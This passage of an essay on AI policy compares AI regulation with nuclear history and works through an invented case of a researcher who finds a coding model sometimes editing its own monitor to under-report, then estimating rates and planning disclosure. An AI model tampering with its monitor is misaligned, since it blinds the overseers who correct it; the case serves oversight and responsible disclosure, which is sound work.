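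The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold by computing power, which is easy to estimate, but developers need less of it for the same ability as methods improve. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, which is just over the threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match that model a year later with about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law altogether. Uranium is easier to regulate by quantity, because no improvement in technique will make a bomb out of a gram of it.

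The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, the successful test of a bomb in July 1945. Clayton names no comparable event when he talks about being first in AI, so a country could be first at something and still be told that the race was not over. This matters for restraint, because Rotblat and Franck could at least say that Germany's surrender had removed the original reason for the work.

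Some of the people giving the warnings run AI companies. Unlike Einstein, who had nothing to sell, Dario Amodei runs a company, Anthropic, that makes more money if customers think its models are powerful. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the companies are telling everyone that if they succeed, there is a good chance that human life will end. He compares this to Russian roulette.

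One reply is that people with a stake in a warning can still be right, and that company heads have seen unreleased models that outsiders have not. Lawrence, too, had a stake in 1949, when he pressed for a hydrogen bomb programme that his own laboratory could expect to work on. A sensible official would check what the warner stands to lose. Amodei's offer to let evaluators into Anthropic means giving up some secrecy, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than his one-in-four estimate. A proposal that would burden only competitors deserves more suspicion. By this standard Coxon, who gave up his job, is more credible than his former employer, though giving up a job does not make a forecast accurate.

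These differences do not affect the more cautious use of nuclear history, because a committee can delay a warning or an official can hold back a petition whether the subject is uranium or software. The differences count most against copying a whole programme, such as a Manhattan Project for AI or an international agency that owns the technology.

### A worked case

Suppose Ana, a researcher at an American AI company, studies the models that write code for training their successors. A separate program monitors their work. She finds that the newest model sometimes edits the monitor to make it report less. In 200 trials of each model, the newest does this six times, the previous one once, and the one before that never. The case and its numbers are invented.

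Ana first estimates the rate at 3 per cent, based on six edits in 200 trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. The company gives the model 10,000 such tasks a month, so she expects about 300 edits. Human reviewers catch nine in ten, which leaves about 30 a month that nobody notices, with a range of roughly 10 to 60. She says her weakest assumption is that the trials resemble real work. She also says the rise from one to six may be luck, because two identical models would differ by this much about one time in eight.

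She says she will withdraw the warning if another team runs 1,000 trials and sees no edits, because the true rate would then very probably be below 0.3 per cent. She does not give a probability of extinction, because her experiment cannot support one.

An official is sure to ask about China. Ana can partly answer by running the same trials on models that several Chinese companies have made available for anyone to download. Physicists in 1939 could not test Germany's uranium this way. If the Chinese models also tamper with monitors, both countries have the problem, and reporting it would be a good first use of the new alert channel. If they don't, she has learned nothing about China's unreleased models and should say so. She does not claim that China is close to superintelligence, because she has no evidence for it. Even if China were catching up, that would not make a model that disables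 its own monitoring any more useful to the United States.

Next she decides what to disclose. Other companies run similar tests and will probably find the same thing within months, so complete silence would gain little. The dangerous details are the exact edit and the instructions that prompt it. Someone could use them to blind a monitor, and future models might learn them from published text. She plans to publish the rates and the general method, and share the details only with her company and other developers' safety teams. She sets publication for 60 days away so that nobody can delay it indefinitely.

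California protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law does not cover every employee or reports to every recipient, so an employee may want to see a lawyer before sending anything outside the company. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Utah proposal to protect employees who disclose problems, but its sponsor withdrew it in 2026 and plans to try again.

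Ana can decide more easily where to send her findings if she separates the people who can check them from the people who have the power to act on them. The British AI Security Institute can repeat her trials but cannot give orders to an American company. The Super Intelligence Force can reach the President but has no AI researcher among its leaders. Trahan's office has a reason to read her work because it is already writing rules on AI systems that help build other models. Ana sends the technical paper to the British institute and a two-page summary to the Force and to Trahan. The summary names the people who can check her findings. She avoids the word "superintelligence", which would mean different things to her three readers. Her company's external auditor should get both documents, but it cannot be the only check because the company chose it.

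If the Force refers the matter to a committee, Ana should ask it a question with a numerical answer. She asks whether the model tampers with its monitor in more than 1 per cent of trials under normal working conditions, and wants the answer within 30 days. A broader question, such as whether the model is safe, could occupy a committee for a year. She proposes that above 1 per cent, companies stop using the model to build its successors without a person checking every change. Below 0.3 per cent, they could carry on, and between the two, the committee would order more trials. The first 1,000 trials would cost about $15,000, and if the government takes three months to approve that, she should look for another reader. She also asks to see the committee's conclusions before it sends them to anyone.

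Last, Ana sets conditions on her help, because the government may want her finding for something else. An intelligence agency could try to use the same edit to blind the monitors on a rival's AI. She writes down that she is helping to protect monitoring systems, that she will reconsider if the work turns to attacking them, and that she will reread the note every six months. If the government offers her a security clearance to join the work, she should first get written permission to say publicly, if she leaves, that she has left and why, without revealing secrets. Rotblat had no such agreement, and his colleagues at Los Alamos thought he had gone home because of his wife.
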